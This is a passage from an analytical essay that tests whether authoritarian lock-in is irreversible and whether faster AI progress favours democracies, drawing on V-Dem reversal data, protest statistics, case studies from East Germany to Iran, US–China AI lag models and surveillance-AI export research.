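The second premise of the argument for speed is that a point is coming after which authoritarian rule is very unlikely to be reversed. A useful test is how often countries have returned to accountable government, and whether they stop returning once a dictatorship has lasted long enough or watches its people closely enough. Collapse rates cannot settle the question, because one dictatorship can replace another.

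### How researchers count reversals

The largest count of reversals is in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024). It uses an index of electoral democracy, running from 0 to 1, from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate the world's governments. The paper covers every decline of at least 0.10 in a country's score since 1900. If a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years of the end of the decline, the decline and recovery together count as a "U-turn". Argentina's score, for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a coup in 1966 and rose to 0.57 by 1974.

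The 2025 version of "When Autocratization Is Reversed: Episodes of U-Turns Since 1900" counts 102 U-turns, in which a decline in democracy is soon followed by a recovery, among 198 declines, or 52 percent. For the last 30 years the share is 73 percent. About 90 percent of U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

The recent share is probably too high, because it leaves out declines that are still under way. In the 2024 version, 32 of the 46 declines that had ended since the mid-1990s were U-turns, but another 40 were continuing. If none of those 40 turns around, the share drops from 70 to 37 percent. Recoveries show up in the data sooner than failures, because a quick recovery ends a decline immediately, while researchers need five years without further change to conclude that a decline has become a stable dictatorship.

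The method also misses some reversals. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and gave way to an elected government in 1983, but this transition does not count as a U-turn because more than five years passed between the decline and the recovery. North Korea and Eritrea cannot have a U-turn because their scores were never high enough to fall by much. The count therefore covers unsettled regimes much better than old and harsh ones, which are the most relevant to lock-in.

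Some U-turns are not reversals. In Tunisia, President Kais Saïed seized extra powers in 2021 and then held elections that most parties boycotted. Because elections raise a country's score, Tunisia still counted as a U-turn until its score fell again. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls this a "technical" U-turn. The closest figure for full reversal is from a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief, which found that 54 percent of democracies that broke down in the last 30 years became democracies again through a U-turn.

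### How many reversals lasted

Most democratic recoveries since 1994 have been short. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82 percent of them kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Of about 20 such countries since then, only Mali and Malawi managed this, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

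Somer and McCoy (2026), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, use a stricter standard and also find few lasting successes. They count 25 countries whose elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990. Only four recovered their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Guatemala and Poland began recovering in 2023. Czechia began in 2021, but its 2025 election returned Andrej Babiš to power, and democracy had declined during his earlier time in office.

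Bianchi and colleagues write that new governments struggle partly because the old rulers' appointees stay in office and block reforms, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. New leaders also find the powers they inherit useful. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had jailed him on trumped-up charges, has since stopped opposition parties from organizing. V-Dem now places Zambia just below the line between democracy and autocracy.

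These relapses are bad for democracy, but they are not evidence of lock-in, because a country that keeps moving between democracy and autocracy still has an uncertain future. In Sri Lanka, voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, and his successor's reforms stalled. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019 and fled the country in 2022 during an economic crisis and mass protests. By 2025, V-Dem gave Sri Lanka the highest democracy score in the country's history. Bianchi and colleagues warn that each authoritarian episode may make the next recovery less likely, but that decline would be gradual.

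### Why protest movements fail more often

Recent protest movements have succeeded less often than earlier ones. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence, and treats a campaign as successful if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 percent, compared with 8 percent for violent campaigns.

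The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports a worse figure for movements that specifically demanded democracy, about 90 percent of which have failed since 2010. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the data behind Chenoweth's earlier work and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. Their criticism does not concern the decline since 2010.

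Chenoweth considers three explanations that focus on governments and the conditions around them. The surviving regimes may be tougher, rulers may have learned to infiltrate and divide movements, and the United States has done less to promote democracy abroad. Chenoweth finds the first unconvincing because observers tend to call a regime unshakable until it falls and weak afterward, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan. Chenoweth also doubts that American pressure ever mattered as much as a movement's size and its ability to win over soldiers and business leaders.

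Chenoweth's preferred explanation is that movements themselves have changed. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of a country's population at its peak, but since 2010 the average has been only 1.3 percent. Organizers rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation. Social media helps them gather a crowd quickly, but it does not build organizations that can plan and negotiate, and it gives police a record of who took part.

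It is hard to separate this explanation from digital repression, because surveillance could be one reason movements are smaller. The results from China, where facial recognition was associated with fewer protests, suggest this. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons for nonviolent activism in an era of digital authoritarianism* (2022) gives examples from Hong Kong, Russia and Myanmar, where the army used Western-made surveillance tools against people resisting its 2021 coup. But the success rate Chenoweth reports for violent campaigns has been falling since the 1970s, well before governments had such tools, so digital repression is unlikely to be the only cause. People also launched more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, 96 compared with 60 in the decade before, so the number of successes has fallen by less than the success rate.

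### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance systems in history. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. Informers had joined most of the small opposition groups, and officers knew that the public was angry. At a meeting on August 31, the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, asked whether there was about to be another uprising like that of June 17, 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed. One of his officers assured him that there was not.

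The East German regime lost control within weeks. On September 11, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left through it. Many who stayed joined the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched there past thousands of armed police, soldiers and militia, who did not fire. The city's officials had no clear order from Berlin, and three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm.

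After that, marching was much less frightening, and a week later the crowd in Leipzig passed 100,000. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, on October 18 and opened the Berlin Wall on November 9. East Germans freely elected a new parliament the following March.

Two other things had weakened the party. Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops stationed in East Germany in their barracks, so Honecker could not count on the tanks that had saved the regime in 1953. The economy was also failing. In late October, the head of the planning commission told the leadership that it would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 percent just to stop foreign debt from growing.

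For decades the Stasi had kept organized opposition small, and it could name most of the leading dissidents. But it could not predict how many ordinary people would march once they saw others do so safely, because those people did not know themselves whether they would. It also could not arrest 70,000 people in an evening. By then the outcome depended on whether men with guns would shoot.

The damage from the Stasi's spying outlasted the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares counties with more and fewer informers. Some regional Stasi offices recruited more heavily than others, and the Stasi might have sent more spies to places that were already poor or restless, so the paper compares counties on either side of the borders between those regions.

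After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and public institutions less, and earned less. In a 2016 version of the study, the economists also found less social activity, less self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s. East Germans recovered inside a rich democracy that took over their courts, police and pensions. A country leaving a similar system without such a neighbor would have to build accountable institutions among people who had learned to distrust institutions and one another.

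### Bangladesh, Syria and Iran

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for 15 years when students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of war veterans. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked them, and the government cut off the internet nationwide for several days. United Nations investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a movement to remove Hasina. On August 5, with crowds marching on the capital and the army unwilling to fire on them, she fled to India.

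Hasina's government could monitor phones and shut down communications, but people marched anyway. It is still unclear whether her fall will be a lasting reversal. V-Dem downgraded Bangladesh to a closed autocracy in 2025, when an unelected interim government was running the country, and voters did not elect a new parliament until February 2026.

The Assad family had ruled Syria since 1970, and its intelligence agencies kept files on a large part of the population. A 2011 uprising became a civil war that Bashar al-Assad seemed to have won with the help of Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. On November 27, rebels in the northwest began an offensive. Assad's soldiers, many of them underpaid conscripts, deserted or retreated, and the rebels reached Damascus on December 8.

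Gohdes's research on the Syrian war shows that surveillance helped Assad find and kill opponents in the places he controlled. Surveillance was of little use against an army that had trained in territory he did not control, and it could not make his own soldiers fight. After his regime collapsed, the rebel commander Ahmed al-Sharaa became president without a popular vote, so authoritarian rule in Syria has not yet been reversed.

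Iran's regime has survived similar pressures. In January 2026, tens of thousands of Iranians protested over the collapsing economy. The authorities shut down the internet and killed protesters while the country was offline (ARTICLE 19, *Together, we can release Iran's chokehold*). The following month, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reported that the government had withstood months of attacks and that human rights experts saw the fiercest repression in decades.

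Reuters interviewed more than 75 people, and their accounts show how the Iranian regime uses digital tools. Investigators jailed a student who had filmed street protests, and later accused him of taking part in the killing of an official. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of a woman living in Istanbul over the daughter's Instagram posts. State media broadcast forced confessions and news of executions, and many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets.

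Iran was already among the world's heaviest users of digital repression, but this did not prevent the January protests. Digital repression was mainly used during and after them, when it hid the killing and helped officers trace people who had taken part or spoken in support. The government apparently wants more of it. *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens* (Aslani, 2026), published by an outlet that openly opposes the regime, reports that the government has revived a plan for wider online surveillance and identity checks, amid infighting and a lucrative trade in software that gets around censorship.

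### What the falls have in common

The clearest difference between Iran and the other three countries is that Iran's security forces kept obeying orders. East German commanders held their fire, the Bangladeshi army refused to shoot, and Syrian soldiers abandoned their posts. All four countries had failing economies, so economic failure may help start a crisis but cannot explain which regimes survive one.

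Losing foreign backing mattered most for rulers who had relied on foreign soldiers, as Honecker and Assad had. Hasina fell even though she had not relied on them. Iran's rulers stayed in power despite losing allies and being attacked directly by two stronger militaries.

Four cases cannot prove that defection is decisive. Defection is also close to being part of the definition of a regime's fall, since a ruler whose forces have all stopped obeying has already lost most of his power. A more useful question is why forces stop obeying. Chenoweth argues that large and varied movements are more likely to include people whom soldiers and officials know or respect. If so, surveillance can protect a regime by keeping movements too small to include many such people, even if it makes no soldier more loyal.

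In countries where elections and courts still have some force, reversal usually happens differently. V-Dem's 2025 brief lists independent judges, honest vote counts, a united opposition and mass protest among the main factors. Protecting the integrity of elections played a part in almost half of all U-turns from 2000 to 2023. Insiders can matter in these countries too. In Hungary, Péter Magyar, who defeated Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026, had belonged to the ruling camp until he broke with Orbán two years earlier, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026).

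### A threshold or a gradual decline

The closest thing to evidence for a point of no return is V-Dem's claim that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years. According to its 2025 brief, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level of democracy after a decline of more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

Some cases since then fit the rule less well. V-Dem's 2026 report lists Bolivia among the democracies that have recovered. In Hungary, a decline that began in 2010 ended when Magyar's party won nearly 70 percent of the seats in parliament, according to Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026). V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018.

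Hungary is not yet an exception to the rule, because it was a liberal democracy in 2010 and is still far from regaining that status. CIVICUS Lens' *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy* predicts that dismantling Orbán's system will be long and difficult, although the new government's two-thirds majority lets it change the constitution, which Poland's reformers could not do. Hungary is also a relatively easy case, because Orbán lost an election and conceded. Either Hungary was less authoritarian than its classification suggested, or a ruler can tilt elections heavily and still lose.

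The ten-year rule is about how long the decline took, not how long the dictatorship has lasted. Argentina's generals dismantled democracy quickly, so the rule would not apply to them however long they stayed in power. East Germany became accountable after 40 years of one-party rule, and Chile after almost 17 years under Augusto Pinochet.

Even if long declines are rarely reversed, that is weak evidence of a threshold past which reversal is impossible. Suppose eight countries have each been in decline for ten years, and researchers watch them for five more. If each has a 2 percent chance of reversal every year, there is a 45 percent chance that none reverses in that time. Reversal would then look impossible, even though each country would have a 64 percent chance of reversing within 50 years.

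The average odds of reversal can also fall over time without any regime becoming stronger. Suppose half of all new autocracies are fragile, with a 20 percent yearly chance of reversal, and half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. The average chance is 11 percent at first, but after ten years most of the fragile regimes have been reversed and the average among the rest is about 4 percent. A researcher who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that dictatorships become more stable with age.

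Some dictatorships probably do become harder to reverse as rulers replace judges, buy up newspapers and jail rivals, but the odds of reversal would still decline gradually. There is no known age of a regime, or density of informers or cameras, beyond which reversals stop. Any argument that a point of no return is coming therefore has to rest on something past dictatorships lacked, such as machines that could replace soldiers who might defect.

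Citizens have reason to act quickly when an elected leader starts to dismantle democracy. In V-Dem's successful cases, citizens and institutions stopped the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six, roughly the time between one national election and the next.

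## Whom faster AI progress helps

The third premise of the argument for speed is that faster AI progress helps free societies and citizens more than it helps authoritarian rulers. This involves two comparisons, one between countries and one between rulers and citizens within a country, and they can have different results. For example, the United States could build far better AI than China while Chinese police still gained more from AI than Chinese dissidents.

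### The world's pace and one country's lead

AI progress has sped up without clearly lengthening the American lead. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best scores on the group's capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Two years after the acceleration, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

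A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader's AI improves by g points a month. The follower's own research adds a fraction r of that, and by learning from the leader the follower also closes a share k of the remaining gap each month. The gap stops growing once the follower gains as many points a month as the leader, which happens at a gap of (1 − r)g/k points. Dividing by the leader's speed turns this into a lag in months:

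lag = (1 − r)/k.

The lag does not depend on the leader's speed, g. If the follower's research runs at 30 percent of the leader's speed and learning closes 10 percent of the gap each month, the lag is seven months. If both countries' research then doubles in speed, the lag is still seven months. These values are illustrative, chosen to match Epoch AI's average.

| Change | Lag in months |
|---|---|
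| None (r = 0.3, k = 0.1) | 7 |
| Both countries' research doubles in speed | 7 |
| The follower's research slows from 30 to 20 percent of the leader's speed | 8 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 8.5 |
| The follower learns from the leader half as fast | 14 |

A lead of the same length can still be a bigger advantage when progress is fast. If AI improves twice as fast, a seven-month lead puts one country twice as many points ahead of the other. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. But the leader would still have only seven months to test its systems, pass laws or negotiate.

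### The United States and China in late 2026

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI varied widely during 2026, depending on the test. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had upset estimates of a lag of six to 12 months. A week later, a joint American and British government evaluation found K3 far behind at cyberattacks, with a score of 32.2 percent compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

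The ranking of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, depended heavily on the choice of test. In October it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked fourth among comparable models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index around real software engineering, scientific research and harder reasoning. On the new version, the model scored 47 and ranked twelfth, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and models from OpenAI and Google at 62.

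The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American models are ahead again"), thinks the new tests are fairer because long, difficult tasks matter more than answering questions. If he is right, the earlier tests hid part of the gap, which weakens a well-known piece of evidence that leads don't last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up permanent safety rules for a temporary lead makes no sense. But a gap can shrink just because both countries' models are nearing the top score on an easy test.

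His conclusion is still plausible, since even the longest lag in Epoch AI's record is little more than a year. Followers sometimes catch up much faster. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model matched an American closed model, though not the best one, in 93 days. Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

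The main reason to expect a longer lead is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. 祁 cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses its own AI in its research. In the model above, this lowers r, because only the leader speeds up. If the leader keeps accelerating, the lag never settles and can keep growing. 祁 expects research to become steadily more automated, but he sees too little evidence so far to say that a lasting difference in speed has formed.

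### What chip controls have done

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Chinese developers have had to work with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

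It is hard to say how much the controls have lengthened the American lead, because Epoch AI's record of the gap starts in 2023 and includes no period without controls for comparison. The controls also gave Chinese engineers a reason to use compute more efficiently. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes efficiency as one explanation for the narrowing gap in the summer of 2026.

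Another explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. 祁 cautions that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details, so nobody can say how much distillation contributed. He thinks people underrate American companies' efforts to block it as a reason the gap is growing again.

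In the model above, blocking distillation lengthens the lead more than chip controls do. Cutting the follower's own research by a third adds one month to the lead, while halving the speed at which it learns from the leader adds seven. The exact figures depend on the assumed values, but learning from the leader is likely to matter a great deal for any follower that does little research of its own. An American company can therefore shorten the country's lead by publishing its methods or releasing its models.

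Neither measure does much to keep AI from the Chinese police. Facial recognition and message sorting need far less computing power than training a frontier model, and last year's models are good enough for many police tasks. Chip controls are better suited to delaying AGI in China than to limiting repression there.

Chinese leaders may also be less focused on AGI than the American debate assumes. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that policymakers in Beijing aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, rather than to build AGI. If so, China could be ahead in adoption even if the US had a long lead in frontier models, and the speed of adoption matters most for surveillance today.

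### Whether a close race is more dangerous

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a long lead partly so that the leader has time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model that supports them. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

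Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. If the follower lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. If the follower cuts its own safety to just below s − Δ, it wins, and the outcome is worth about s − Δ to it. The follower will therefore cut its safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to do so.

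If full safety takes a year of work and enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader four months ahead can reach a third of full safety, which leaves a two in three chance of disaster. A leader seven months ahead can reach 58 percent, and a leader a year ahead can be completely safe. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so at an enmity of 0.5, a six-month lead is enough for full safety.

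A later model lets both countries wait and learn more before they deploy anything, and its results are less favorable to long leads. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance, the follower holds back and the risk is lower than in a close race. If they are very hostile and the follower is nearly good enough to win, it gambles because it can win only by cutting corners on safety, and the risk of disaster falls if it catches up.

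China may be in this dangerous position because it is capable, several months behind and on bad terms with the leader. If so, extending the American lead from six months to nine could make Chinese developers more reckless, while extending it to several years could make them give up the gamble. The working paper does not specify how long a lead would be needed to make them give up, so it doesn't show whether the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough. If Chan is right that China is not aiming for AGI, its government would have less reason to gamble.

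Both models are about a disaster that harms everyone, such as an accident or a loss of control, but the winner might welcome authoritarian lock-in. Lock-in enters the models mainly through enmity, e. An American official who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship will set e close to 1, and so may a Chinese official who expects the United States to use its victory to overthrow the Communist Party. The more both sides believe the lock-in argument, the less safety they will choose at any given lead.

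### What a democracy would do with a lead

A lead in AI protects freedom only if the leading country uses it for that purpose. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Communist takeovers of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The bomb may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, although historians cannot prove that it did.

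An AI lead might likewise stop a dictatorship from conquering the world but not free people who already live under one. That would still be valuable, because global lock-in is harder to escape than national lock-in. But the precedent may understate what a lead could achieve, because AI is more flexible than a bomb. For instance, a country with much better AI could help people get around censorship without threatening to kill anyone.

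In 2019 the United States tried to use its technological advantage against digital repression. It restricted sales of American technology to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. However, an Associated Press investigation published in September 2025 found that American companies had helped design and build much of China's surveillance system.

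In May 2025 the Trump administration backed deals to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with large numbers of advanced AI chips. Both are authoritarian regimes, and Saudi Arabia is among the heaviest users of digital repression in Frantz and colleagues' data. The deals may help limit China's influence over these countries, but they also give two ruling families more powerful AI. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

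The United States has also been an unreliable supporter of tools for dissidents. In March 2025 the government moved to cancel the Open Technology Fund's grant. The fund, which pays for software that evades censorship, had to sue to keep its money.

American governments have therefore used their lead in AI mainly to compete with China, and only sometimes to oppose dictatorship as such. A lead could still prevent a global lock-in under Beijing, the outcome Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear most. It is much less certain to reduce the risk in Saudi Arabia or other friendly autocracies that are buying AI.

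### Speeding up protection first

Some researchers think that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. In a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea by distinguishing technologies that raise risk from three kinds that lower it. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes provide the same benefit without the danger.

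Surveillance technology has safer versions, defenses and substitutes. A camera that blurs every face unless a judge orders otherwise is safer than one that stores them all. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, defends against a government that collects everyone's messages. A paper ticket or an anonymous travel card can replace a subway gate that scans faces.

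Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defense, but also for decentralization, democracy and differential development. He wants to speed up tools that make it easier to defend than to attack, in areas such as cybersecurity, disease control and reliable information. He especially favors tools that work without a central authority. Government surveillance that protects citizens from criminals also gives the government a means of controlling them.

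This program is compatible with parts of both arguments about speed, since people who favor speed and people who want to delay AGI can both pay for better encryption now.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective, though. Automatic translation lets a Uyghur speaker read foreign news, but it also lets a police officer who knows no Uyghur read the speaker's messages. Encryption protects dissidents as well as the officials who plan their arrest. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can also increase the total danger, because rivals then deploy more powerful versions. Similarly, a legislature might approve a national camera network because it blurs faces, and a later government could switch the blurring off.

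### How rulers and citizens use today's AI

Governments have found uses for generative AI in censorship and surveillance. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from business owners. Older filters search for banned words, which people avoid with puns and nicknames. A language model can recognize what a complaint is about even without a banned word.

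OpenAI described two similar projects the same year. In February it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on software for finding calls to protest against China on Western social media. The operators said they were building the software for Chinese security services, and it appeared to run on Llama, an American model that Meta lets anyone download. In October OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

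Police also use older kinds of AI in new places. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran had put facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university to catch women not wearing head coverings. That month, Hungary banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. In June, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway. The crowd was too large to punish, as in Leipzig in 1989, and the police later said they would not act against the marchers.

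Democracies use tools of this kind too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and police systems in Russia and Xinjiang. They found some of the same enabling features under both kinds of government, such as weak rules against misuse and staff who skipped the human checks meant to limit the system.

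Citizens have fewer documented successes, and many of their best tools, such as encrypted messaging and software that gets around blocked websites, are not AI and predate generative AI. But AI has made such software easier to write. In July 2025 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released Bitchat, an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth without the internet. He wrote the first version in a weekend, reportedly with an AI coding assistant. When Nepal's government blocked most social media that September, tens of thousands of people there downloaded it.

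Fast development had a downside in this case as well. Within days of the release, a security researcher showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contact, which could expose a protester to arrest. Bitchat also cannot replace a political movement. In January 2026, Uganda cut off the internet just before a presidential election. The opposition leader Bobi Wine had urged his supporters to install the app, but President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, was declared the winner again.

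AI can also explain laws and help people get around censorship. During Kenya's 2024 tax protests, developers built a chatbot to answer questions about the disputed finance bill. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors block. Anyone with enough computing power can run it. This is the reverse of the Llama case, because foreigners' changes made a Chinese model more useful for free speech.

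| What AI can do | How rulers use it | How citizens use it | What else decides the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read huge amounts of text | Flag critical posts and messages | Search official documents and explain laws | Whether the police can read private messages |
| Recognize faces | Find people who protest | Identify abusive officers | Who has the cameras and identity photos |
| Translate | Monitor minorities and exiles | Read and publish abroad | Whether foreign sites are reachable |
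| Write and test software | Find flaws that let spyware into phones | Build and repair secure apps | Who finds the flaws first |

Rulers usually have the advantage in the right-hand column because they own the identity databases, can order a phone company to hand over messages, and can punish people for having the wrong app. Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and from September it required new phones to come with a state-backed messenger called Max. Better AI on a citizen's phone does not stop a government from doing this. End-to-end encryption is one of the few tools that removes a ruler's advantage, since even a very capable language model cannot analyze messages it cannot read.

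### Who buys surveillance AI

*AI-tocracy* described a loop in which police contracts inside China improve Chinese facial recognition. Two years later, the same four economists examined whether the loop reaches other countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They found 1,636 deals in facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They started from a Carnegie Endowment report on surveillance, searched company websites and news reports, and had people check each deal. They compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and lasers.

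Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 deals to export surveillance AI to 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57. China was much more likely to export surveillance AI than would be expected from its exports of other advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues attribute this partly to subsidies and to the contracts and data that companies get from the Chinese police. Companies that won such contracts later became more likely to export.

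Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced technology would suggest. But they signed fewer deals on average than mature democracies, 8.5 per country against 18.2. After adjusting for income and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy from any given exporter.

The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 surveillance deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. Compared with China's other advanced exports, being an autocracy or weak democracy raised the chance of a surveillance deal with China by about 22 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. Chinese foreign aid did not explain this pattern, and American exports did not favor autocracies or weak democracies.

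Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that unrest prompted them. This matches the behavior of police departments within China. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and neither group bought more of China's other advanced products.

Purchases of Chinese systems during unrest coincided with declines in the quality of elections, measured by whether the opposition could run freely, the media were biased, voting was peaceful and monitors were present. Mature democracies that bought these systems had no such decline.

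This does not prove that the cameras damaged elections. A president facing protests may buy cameras, arrest rivals and intimidate newspapers in the same year, and elections would get worse even if the cameras never worked. Beraja and colleagues describe the purchases as part of a wider effort to consolidate control. Their data also stop in 2021, and they count deals without weighting them by size because they could find prices for only about 5 percent.

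The exports show that a country can lead in one kind of AI without leading in all of them. American laboratories had the best language models throughout the years Epoch AI covers, while China had already become the largest exporter of surveillance AI. 祁 thinks China's industries and video platforms may give it lasting advantages in other kinds of AI, such as video and robotics. Faster progress in American chatbots would not by itself take customers away from Chinese camera companies, nor would slower progress.

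### Which tools spread faster

Faster frontier progress brings new abilities to rulers and citizens sooner, mostly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how open models spread Chinese AI around the world and help China stay near the frontier despite its limited computing power.

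Citizens can adopt a new tool faster than governments can. A protester can install an app in a minute, but Chinese police departments typically bought facial recognition in the quarter after unrest and took about a year to change their hiring. Governments get more out of a tool once they have it, though, because they can connect it to records and cameras they already own. Faster AI progress may therefore favor citizens for a few months, then governments for longer.

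The effect also depends on what limits each side. Secret police have never had enough people to read everything, and language models remove that limit. Protest movements mostly lack size and organization, if Chenoweth is right about why they have been failing, and chatbots help less with those problems. This suggests that general progress in language models helps rulers more, at least where messages are not encrypted. Nobody has measured this, and the study of unrest and facial recognition in China cannot show it because it ended before such models were widely used.

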